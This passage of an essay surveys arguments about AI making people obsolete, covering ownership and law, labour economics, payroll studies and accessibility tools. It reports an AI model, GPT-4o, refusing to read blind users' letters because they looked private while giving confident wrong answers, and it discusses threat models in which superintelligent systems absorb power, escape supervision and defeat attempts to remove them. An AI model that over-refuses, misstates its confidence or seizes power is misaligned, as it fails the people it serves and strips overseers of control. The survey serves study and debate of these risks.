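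Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it exists. His examples suggest that a decline would probably not be smooth and unopposed. They are weaker evidence that the opposition would win, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

### Whether ownership, votes and law could protect people

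Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and, in the last resort, revolt. Leontief had already made part of this reply to his own comparison with horses: people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". He wanted to share out the remaining work by shortening the working week, with public payments to keep up family incomes. Shorter hours had a precedent in American manufacturing, where the average week had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while living standards rose.

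*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that the critic who wrote them calls very rough, develops the point about ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their owners, who are people. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give people the proceeds. The critic concludes that power would probably end up with a few people rather than slip away from everyone. The critic guesses that if AI systems reliably did what they were meant to do, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

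This is a strong objection to a claim about all of humanity, but most people could take little comfort from it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. Those people would lose their wages and have almost no dividends to replace them, unless voters made the owners share theirs.

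Alaska has done something like this with oil. Its voters approved a public fund by two to one, and in 2014 the fund paid every eligible resident $1,884. So voters can claim part of the income that their own labour does not produce. But the payment only supplemented people's wages, and one that replaced them would have to be many times larger. It would also have to survive every later election and every lobbying campaign against it.

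Wealth might not protect even the wealthy. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points to the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital in most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Much of the new wealth then came from factories and railways, and the landowners' dominance faded even where nobody confiscated their estates. Someone who owns shares today could similarly find that the growth has gone to companies founded after she invested. In the notes, the critic suggests having a highly capable AI invest on the owner's behalf, an option the aristocracy lacked. That works as long as the AI is loyal and the best investments are open to the owner.

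Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn a living, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single change in the law could ruin them. Defenders of legal protection reply that pensioners mostly live without fear of such a change, and that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined. Both points are true today, when the judges and police who enforce the law are people, and when pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear what would preserve these legal protections if machines enforced the law and paid the taxes.

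Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. People could similarly remain the official owners and rulers while AI systems ran everything. Yet English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and had him executed, and another fled the country in a revolution. If a loss of power on that scale usually takes a visible fight, people would have some warning.

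People made obsolete might have little power to fight back, however. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and many revolts have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Neither could happen at a company without staff or in an army without human soldiers. Votes might count for longer, if those in office continued to respect the results. In the notes, the critic proposes dealing with these problems as they appear, because a gradual process leaves time to study it. But people who wait will have less to withhold when they bargain. Ownership, votes and law could protect people who are no longer needed, and the best time to secure those protections is before that happens.

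### Whether the owners would stay in control

If a few people keep power, they will presumably be the heads of the leading states and AI companies. The critic asks in the notes how such people could lose it with truthful AI advisers to warn them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, thinks they would lose it to the machines themselves. He argues in his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents, which would far surpass people in ability, "would absorb power, not grant it".

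Aguirre defines control of an AI system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people could not have this degree of control over a superintelligence. One reason he gives is that they would be competing for control against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. He also argues that people could not supervise a superintelligence even if its goals matched ours perfectly, because it would think too fast and in too much depth for them to follow.

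*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) suggests that such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. If a company director's system thinks only 100 times as fast as she does, it does 800 hours of thinking during her eight-hour day, which is 20 working weeks for a person. She has time to read only a summary, which the system wrote. She owns the company and can give any order, but she knows only what the system has told her about the choices. Her position is close to that of the ministers who approve whatever their AI systems recommend.

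The critic and Aguirre disagree mainly about whether a person who approves decisions she cannot understand is still in control. The critic thinks a system with the right goals might even increase the person's control over what happens, because it would make better decisions than she could. On that view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Aguirre's answer depends on a level of ability that no existing system has, and it is much less persuasive for systems that are only somewhat better than people.

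In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales also points out that much of the debate has tried to establish that AI systems might gain vast power. This does not by itself show that people would lose theirs, and an argument for obsolescence has to establish both. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of human power to competition for jobs and resources, and Aguirre attributes it to the failure of supervision.

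### Whether kind masters would make it acceptable

Butler thought that people would be comfortable under the machines. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said similarly that if we are lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that living under machines would be a disaster however well they treated us. He draws on the *republican* theory of freedom, which is named after a tradition of political thought, not a party.

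According to Philip Pettit, the theory's best-known living advocate, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning at will and without having to consider the other's interests. This is true even if it never interferes. A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner, who can shut the door at any moment, allows it.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might escape the charge. It might interfere only for our own good, but so might a benevolent dictator, and people under a dictator are not free. It might ask what we want and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow grants that AI can serve as a tool in this way. But citizens can live freely under a government's power only because they can remove the government if its reasons do not convince them. Most people who worry about superintelligence describe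 it as able to defeat any attempt to remove it.

Sparrow argues that we would remain at an AI's mercy even if engineers guaranteed that it would never want to harm us, because it still could if it wanted to. He thinks only an AI incapable of acting against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If someone did, the machine might be permanently stuck with a mistaken idea of our interests.

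Many people would reject Sparrow's standard. The woman who got a guide dog after going blind gave up some control, but many people in her place would call that a gain in freedom. Sparrow can accept this case, because she depends on the dog without being in its power and can put down the harness whenever she likes. Young children are a harder case for him, because they can have good lives even though their parents have enormous power over them. That power is limited, however, since parents answer to the law and children grow up.

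The aristocrats are a fairer test. They lost their dominance as a class, yet many went on living comfortably, and few people now regret the change. If a good life consists of health, company and interesting things to do, people looked after by machines could have one, perhaps a better one than most people have had so far. Anyone who thinks only welfare matters has no reason to mind the loss of power in itself.

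Such a person still has to ask how long the comfort would last. The aristocrats lost power to other human beings, who needed many of the same things and were bound by the same laws. The remaining horses are less secure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that horses have survived largely because some people are fond of them, and that there would be far fewer if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride. People kept in comfort by an AI would likewise have no way to object if it found something it liked better.

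Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. A parent whose child has an incurable disease might agree at once if a superintelligence could cure it. Sparrow's argument establishes that people would lose something important under the rule of kind machines, but it cannot establish that the loss would always outweigh the benefits. Some people also think that a successor would be worth welcoming in its own right.

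### What a policy of building aids would change

People who want developers to prioritize AI that assists people can accept nearly all of this argument, but they deny that its first premise, that AI will come to do nearly everything people do, has to come true. Aguirre observes that current AI systems may be highly capable, general or autonomous, but that none yet combines all three at the level of the most able people. He thinks this combination would allow machines to replace people wholesale. If developers choose to leave out one of the three, the first premise will be false.

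The second premise, that competition pushes everyone towards replacement, is more of a problem for supporters of building aids. If that premise is true, competition will also push developers to abandon a policy of building aids, just as the rival shop put pressure on the first. The policy therefore needs either rules that bind competitors or aids good enough to win customers without rules.

Supporters of AI that assists people agree that income and influence depend on being useful to others, so they hope to protect both by keeping people useful. Leontief would instead have let machines take over the work and used public policy to share the income. He dismissed proposals to favour methods that use more labour as "Luddite medicine" that would slow technical progress and do more harm than the disease. His plan is easier for engineers but harder politically, because the income must still be shared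 after people have lost the power to strike.

A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the kind of machine that supporters of assistive AI have in mind. This AI acts as a part of its user and accepts her corrections. The comment compares it to prosthetic legs, which let her walk somewhere herself, as opposed to a sedan chair, in which other people carry her there.

Even so, several narrow aids could together replace people. An insurance office with 40 clerks might buy one program that reads claim forms, another that flags possible fraud, a third that calculates the payment and a fourth that drafts the letter. At first, each program would help a clerk, who would check its work and decide what happens next. If the company then linked the programs and kept only two clerks for unusual cases, the other 38 would lose their jobs, even though none of the programs could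 do anything outside insurance.

Horses lost almost all their work in much the same way. Tractors replaced them for ploughing, lorries for hauling goods and cars for carrying passengers, without anyone building a general-purpose artificial horse.

Linked programs of this sort would not amount to a successor, because the insurance company still has directors and the country still has voters. But they could make a great many people obsolete. They might also weaken the control of those who remain because, as Bales notes, using AI systems in more and more settings could make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. A regulator who checked the insurance company's purchases one at a time would have approved all four programs as aids.

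## The economists' case for AI that makes human skill more valuable

The regulator might have done better to ask how the four programs would affect the clerks' pay. Some economists judge every new machine by whether it makes a person's skill worth more or less to an employer who has the machine. By that test, a tool can harm workers even while it assists one of them. These economists think developers build too few tools that make skill more valuable.

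### How imitation costs workers their bargaining power

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson starts by distinguishing substitutes from complements. A substitute does a worker's tasks, so her employer needs her less. A complement makes her work more valuable, as a bulldozer does for a builder who used to dig with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks machines that imitate people tend to be substitutes, while machines that let people do something new are complements.

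Suppose one engineer at a paper mill is the only person who can keep its old boiler running. She can ask for a raise, and the managers will listen when she objects to their plans, because they cannot have her knowledge without her. If the company trains an AI system on ten years of her repairs, the company will own that knowledge and can copy it to all its mills. Brynjolfsson draws here on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an asset that others cannot do without gets more of the money and more say in decisions.

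A government could tax the mill's owners to support the engineer, but she would have little bargaining power if it later cut the payments. Brynjolfsson calls this situation, in which people without power cannot improve their position, the *Turing Trap*, after Turing's imitation game.

He also thinks imitation is a poor use of the technology. If the legendary inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots. But their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value that economies have created since then came from new goods and services. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

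New abilities have often been good for workers as well. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Brynjolfsson admits that this pattern may not continue.

He gives several reasons why people choose imitation anyway. A researcher who copies a human ability already knows the task is possible. A manager can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving within weeks, whereas redesigning a business around new abilities is slow and uncertain.

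The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI that does what people cannot do will still need people. Brynjolfsson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, describing a program whose chess was "almost alien", but that program does not need a grandmaster's help. A machine raises a person's bargaining power only if that person supplies something it lacks. Brynjolfsson expected people to keep supplying a great deal. Reading mammograms is only one of a radiologist's 27 listed tasks, and when he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations, they found none in which machine learning could do every task. The AI agents of 2026 can do a much wider range of tasks than the systems he had in mind, so these findings are less reassuring now.

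### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise earns money only if it is needed for valuable work and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both direct traffic to keep people safe, but an American crossing guard typically earns around $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller trains for years.

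Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by their effects on output per hour, the value of expertise, and *labour's share*, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
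| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established workers | May rise or fall |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises | Rises |

A better hand tool, the first entry, can raise or lower a worker's earnings. Suppose an electrician wires 10 rooms a week at $150 each and earns $1,500. With an electric stripper she can wire 12. If customers will still pay $140 a room, she earns $1,680. But her competitors have bought the same tool, and if competition pushes the price down to $120, she earns $1,440, less than before even though she wires more rooms. A faster stripper could also raise or lower her earnings. Neither tool changes labour's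 share much, because electricians still do the same tasks.

The cable-laying robot does take a task away from electricians, and what they knew about that task loses its value. How much this hurts workers depends on which task the machine takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

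Fibre-optic cabling had the opposite effect. Builders needed people who could plan and maintain a new kind of network, and few people knew how. Acemoglu and colleagues think the steady arrival of such work is the main reason that two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

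They call only this last kind unambiguously pro-worker, since it raises the demand for expertise without making anyone's existing expertise more common. "Unambiguously" may overstate the benefit, because the people who get the new tasks may not be the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced American factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that require far more education. Some new jobs also need little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them low-paid jobs in warehouses and delivery.

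### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

In 2024 the United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for its mechanics.

The first is the Aviation Maintenance Automator. A worker wears a hard hat fitted with cameras and sensors, and the system shows her which part to inspect and which bolt to turn. It would supposedly let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain a plane. The airline would still need human workers, at least until robots become dexterous enough, but it would have no reason to pay them a trained mechanic's wages.

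The AMT Assistant is for trained mechanics. A mechanic uploads photographs and test readings, and the system asks questions, suggests what to check next and fills in the paperwork. It lets her take on rarer and harder faults, and it helps novices learn faster. By any ordinary standard this is an aid, because the mechanic directs the work and is responsible for the repair.

It could also cut her pay. Suppose that only 10 senior mechanics at one airport can trace a certain kind of hydraulic fault, and that such faults keep all of them busy. The airline then has to pay enough to keep them. If the Assistant lets 30 junior mechanics trace the same faults, the seniors lose that advantage unless there is also more difficult work to do. The juniors may earn more, and passengers may fly on safer planes.

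Building AI to assist people does not guarantee anyone's income. A developer can keep a worker in charge of every decision and still make her skill so common that employers pay little for it. Supporters of assistive AI who hope to keep workers from becoming obsolete need to consider how many more people the tool will enable to do the same job.

AMT Liftoff, the third tool, avoids the problem by training aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft, first in simulations and then with live advice on the job. Almost nobody does this work yet, so newcomers don't take it from others. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare, and that today's trainees may resent an improved version that trains their competitors. They say less about how the mechanics' value depends on the system's limits. A system that can teach spacecraft repair and advise mechanics as they work already has much of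 the necessary knowledge, so mechanics keep their value only while it can't do the physical work or match their judgement.

The real examples from Acemoglu and colleagues are harder to classify. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers took to write maintenance reports, but no one has data on how it affected wages. A Chinese delivery platform gave riders with hearing impairments a chatbot that speaks to customers for them, and their reviews caught up with those of other riders. The economists count the chatbot as pro-worker AI, but by their own definitions it looks more like expertise-levelling, because it let these riders do something that others could already do.

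A tool's effect on workers also depends on how employers use it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through each job and checks the result, and compare it with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology. The assistant is meant to give workers more independence and the app to control them, but they admit that an employer could use the assistant for control too.

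### Is the market failing?

Acemoglu and colleagues think firms need encouragement to buy pro-worker tools, even though the tools should raise output, because bad incentives and a misguided ideology hold such tools back. They call the evidence for a shortage anecdotal. In the abstract of their Brookings paper, they blame market failures for "systematic underinvestment". In the abstract of the working-paper version, they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

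Economists say that a market fails when people respond sensibly to the prices they face and together produce less value than they could have. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river because it does not pay for the damage. A mechanic's pay cut is not a market failure, because cheaper repairs may save airlines and passengers more than she loses.

The strongest of the alleged market failures involves workers who are hard to replace. Suppose a company's hit product yields $10 million a year, beyond what the staff could earn elsewhere, to divide between staff and owners. The workers can claim $4 million of it because they have special knowledge. The company could buy an AI system that makes them replaceable but does the work less well, so that the total falls to $9 million and the workers' share to $1 million. The owners' share rises from $6 million to $8 million, so they buy the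 system even though it destroys $1 million a year. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. This meets the strict definition of a market failure, but they do not estimate how much AI investment it explains. Managers who automate to weaken a union could cause the same kind of loss.

The problem with developers' incentives comes mostly from their customers, because developers will sell automation if customers want it. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might correct itself in the long run if pro-worker tools really are more profitable.

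They also blame *path dependence*, in which earlier choices determine what is profitable now. The leading AI companies have become good at building and selling automation software, and start-ups build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. Specialising in what one does well is not inefficient in itself, but it becomes a market failure if dominant companies keep better products out, or if early work on pro-worker tools would help later developers who never pay for it. Both are plausible, but the paper does not measure either.

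Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI researchers follow an ideological vision that treats AGI as the highest goal. A mistaken belief is not a market failure, because investors who fund the wrong products lose money and competitors who know better can profit. A mistake may last longer, though, when a few companies make most of the decisions. The focus on AGI is also a mistake only if AGI is a long way off, as Acemoglu and colleagues think. A company that expects very capable general systems within a few years has good reason not to spend those years developing a training tool for mechanics.

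Brynjolfsson makes a better argument, that when a town loses its jobs, the harm spreads through addiction, early deaths and failing communities to people who never worked for the employer. Concentrated wealth can also buy political power. An employer deciding whether to automate bears none of these harms, just as a factory doesn't bear the harm from polluting a river. American tax law adds to the bias toward automation because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, it taxes hiring more heavily than software. Both points suggest that firms automate more than they should, but they don't show that officials could tell in advance which inventions will create tasks for people and which will remove them.

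### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes that complaint about the whole framework. He wants technology to raise incomes and spread them more equally, but he doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

Gans objects mainly to the definition, which requires a tool both to expand what workers can do and to make that capability more valuable. Expanding what workers can do tends to make a capability common, but it usually has to be scarce to become more valuable. Gans also thinks that most people, if asked which of the five kinds are good for workers, would include labour-augmenting and expertise-levelling tools, both of which Acemoglu and colleagues call ambiguous.

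Gans adds that education also levels expertise. When only a few people could read and write, they benefited greatly from it, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Nobody calls schools bad for workers for that reason, and he is confident that Acemoglu and colleagues, as teachers, would not either.

Acemoglu and colleagues call levelling technologies ambiguous rather than harmful, and say that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. By that standard, mass literacy was worth having even though its effect on wages was uncertain. Making a skill more common also does not necessarily make it less valuable, because scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. Air travel grew so fast that airlines employed more pilots even as each pilot carried more passengers. Similarly, a tool could double the number of capable mechanics and still raise their pay if demand for their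 work more than doubled.

With this answer, however, whether a tool is pro-worker depends on future demand, which its designers cannot control and can rarely predict. Gans illustrates the problem with one of the paper's own examples, an AI tool that suggests how a teacher might regroup a class and which lessons to give each group. The tool might make good teachers more valuable, or it might allow many more people to teach well, which would count as levelling.

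Gans has also argued, with fellow economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, that automating one person's task can augment many other people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of taxis. City taxi drivers used to need expert knowledge of streets and routes, but ride-hailing apps removed that need. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent, while their earnings fell relative to the average for the whole economy. The software automated established drivers' most valuable knowledge, but it aided newcomers. Shneiderman uses navigation apps as an example of a good aid.

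Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the newcomers gained and that they vastly outnumber the drivers who lost. They still don't call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it turned the drivers' expertise into a commodity. Gans and his colleagues have the stronger argument here if the aim is to help as many workers as possible. But Acemoglu and colleagues' worry is justified if the aim is to keep people hard to replace, because a company that has already stopped relying on its drivers' knowledge has less left to automate. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities and threaten both newcomers and veterans.

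### What payroll records show

If the framework is right, employment should fall where employers use AI to take over tasks and hold up where they use it to help workers. Researchers can partly check this prediction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026.

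They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could affect. But employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 by June 2026, 19 per cent fewer than the roughly 110 in the other three fifths. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

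Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs. This fits poorly with a theory about the value of expertise, though wages may take longer to adjust than hiring, and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic has Claude label conversations by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with Claude (augmentation). The researchers then compared employment growth across occupations, accounting for both kinds of use and total use together. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation had no clear effect on this age group. For workers aged 41 to 49,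 employment grew about 2 percentage points more where augmentation was one standard deviation higher. Newer data from Anthropic gave similar results for both age groups.

This is what the framework predicts, and few other studies have tested it so directly. But the measure is indirect, because it records conversations with one company's AI system, labelled by that system, rather than what employers did with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that it mostly captures AI applied to existing tasks and only partly reflects the creation of new ones. So the study provides some evidence for the distinction between automation and augmentation, but little about technology that creates new tasks, the only kind that Acemoglu and colleagues call unambiguously pro-worker.

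Freelance markets offer a second clue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research which found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. AI had created new tasks for machine learning programmers. But the research compares demand for different skills, so it does not show how different ways of using AI affect demand for the same skill.

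### Is remote work to blame instead?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for education, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which figure is more accurate. If AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education hides part of its effect, but if the pandemic separately damaged graduates' prospects, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

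The gap is also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in ADP's sample and about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Firms in ADP's sample are larger than average, and some young people may have found jobs at firms outside it.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a rival explanation, which is remote work. Experienced staff find it harder to supervise and teach a beginner who works from home, so a firm with remote staff has reason to hire people who already know the job. The jobs people can do from home, such as software development, are also largely the ones most exposed to AI, so a researcher who looks only at AI may blame it for the effects of remote work.

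Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

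The timing of the fall in junior hiring also favours remote work over AI as the explanation. The junior share of hiring was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter forklightning. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also tied unemployment among young graduates to remote work and not to AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). In Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask finds lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

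Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for remote work reduced their gap only from about 18 points to 15. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They accept that exposed occupations were already slipping before ChatGPT, but attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022 those occupations were back at about their 2018–2019 position relative to others, and they then kept falling for more than three years.

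The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one mainly by age and the other by the position and the person's work history, so neither result refutes the other. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025. They also do not separate automating uses of AI from augmenting ones, and remote work does not obviously explain why young workers did worst where people hand whole tasks to Claude. On present evidence, AI probably accounts for some of the decline in junior hiring, but nobody can say how much.

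The same AI system may help one worker and replace another in the same office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge that people can write down and complements the kind they pick up through practice. A senior engineer might use a coding system to help her do work she would once have given to a graduate. Her skill becomes more valuable because the firm needs her to judge the results. But she acquired that skill by doing the routine work that the system now does, and a firm that hires no graduates will have nobody to take over from her when she retires.

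## The case for general-purpose systems, and for successors

A firm that expects AI to do the senior engineer's job too has less reason to worry about who will take over from her. Many people hope AI will do such jobs, or see no reason to prevent it. Some of them also want AI that assists people, but think general-purpose systems do this best. Others point out that people often want a job done and don't care whether a person does it. A few would be glad to see AI succeed humanity.

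### One general model for many needs

The app Be My Eyes connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who look through the user's phone camera and describe what they see. Be My Eyes (2026) reports more than a million blind and low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers. The app also offers Be My AI, which sends the user's photo to a general-purpose model run by OpenAI, reads back a description, and lets the user ask questions about the photo.

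Suppose a blind woman receives a letter giving her a ten o'clock appointment in another town. One program could read the letter aloud and another could find her a train, but she would have to carry the details from one to the other. A general-purpose assistant could read the letter, use it to plan the journey and describe the station entrance when she arrives, even if nobody had foreseen that she would need all of this on the same day.

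Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), a company announcement, describes how Donald Overton, an American veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, now finds his way through airports with AI glasses instead of a backpack full of devices. Guide Dogs, a charity that trains guide dogs, also recommends general models. Its *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment* shows a man using Gemini to hear a description of the scene in front of him.

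For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. One woman used it to keep watch on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A potter asked it how his clay pieces would look to sighted people. It seems unlikely that a company would build a separate product for either use.

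In an earlier study by the same group, participants used a model that could only write captions, and about 32 per cent of its descriptions matched what a person would have said. GPT-4o described about 92 per cent of photos without a false detail. The researchers scored the two studies differently, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, users' average satisfaction also rose, from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5.

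GPT-4o did much worse when participants asked it questions. It gave a wholly or partly false answer to 22 per cent of the 549 questions answerable from the photos. The figure was about 35 per cent for requests to read text, and the errors included wrong cooking times and doses of medicine. One man asked whether his cheese had any blue mould. The app's answer was no, but a friend with him could see it.

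Unlike a well-trained guide dog, GPT-4o often refused at the wrong moments. It declined to read some letters because they looked private, yet it gave confident answers about text too unclear to read. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes similar overconfidence in 13 freely available models tested as visual aids, which tended to give their most confident answers to the hardest questions.

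These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But accuracy is only part of the problem. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reports a University of Maryland finding that Be My AI often gives blind users a long answer instead of the detail they need.

All this could be an argument for narrow tools. A program built only to read medicine labels, and tested on thousands of them, might be much safer than a model that will attempt anything. In *Using Be My AI*, Be My Eyes itself tells users not to rely on the service for medicines, doses or other safety matters.

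Defenders of general models can reply that developers can correct these faults without giving up generality. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose training general models to act as good visual assistants, for example by showing them how skilled human assistants handle the same requests. Human helpers can also cover the gaps. AI still cannot reliably tell a user how many stairs are left, for instance, but a Be My AI user can call a volunteer from the same chat. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reports that Aira, a company whose trained staff do similar work, has added AI but plans to keep all of its few hundred human agents.

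The evidence from accessibility therefore counts against demanding that aids be narrow, as Jarrahi and Ahalt came close to doing when they asked for models trained on a single field. But it does not count against building aids. Be My AI does nothing until the user sends a photo, and the user decides what to do with the answer. In Aguirre's terms, it is general but has almost no autonomy.

Supporters of assistive AI still have to explain how to fund it. Be My AI is free to its users, and contracts with corporate customers pay for it. Its million users pay nothing, so they could not have financed the model behind it, which OpenAI also sells to firms that want to automate their work. If developers stopped building AI to replace people, someone other than those firms would have to cover the cost of general models. The hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots for their own purposes might,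 but nobody has shown that they would pay enough.

### When people want the work done without a worker

These services benefit blind people partly by replacing the human helper they would otherwise have to ask. Overton told Meta that he and his wife could now have "a normal date night" because his glasses read him the menu. Someone who uses an app to read a medical letter can keep its contents from the neighbour who would otherwise have read it out.

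An aid that improves a doctor's judgement does nothing for a patient who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. She needs the doctor's work done. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out that automating one person's task can augment many other people, and in this case an automated diagnosis would let the patient, or a local nurse, decide what to do next.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), Microsoft's head of AI, expects "medical superintelligence" to arrive within a few years and make expert care available everywhere. He reports that Microsoft's system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. The doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks, so the comparison favours the system. But this patient would otherwise get no diagnosis, and even a much weaker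 system might improve her chances.

Faster research could help far more people. Suppose a treatment will save 100,000 lives a year once someone discovers it. If automated laboratories find it five years sooner, it will save an additional 500,000 lives. The same reasoning supports the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to build.

The founders of the start-up Mechanize want "the full automation of the economy", according to their launch statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. The company makes simulated workplaces in which developers can train and test AI agents. It is unusually open about its goal. In The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that technology executives used to assure him they were only augmenting workers.

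Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between assistive tools and autonomous agents a false one. Their example is cleaning rooms. A hotel with 1,000 rooms would need 50 cleaners if each cleaned 20 rooms a day. Better equipment might let each of them clean 25, cutting the staff to 40, but every room would still take some of a person's time. Robots that clean on their own would remove that limit. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job, so assistive tools will be competitive only until AI can work alone.

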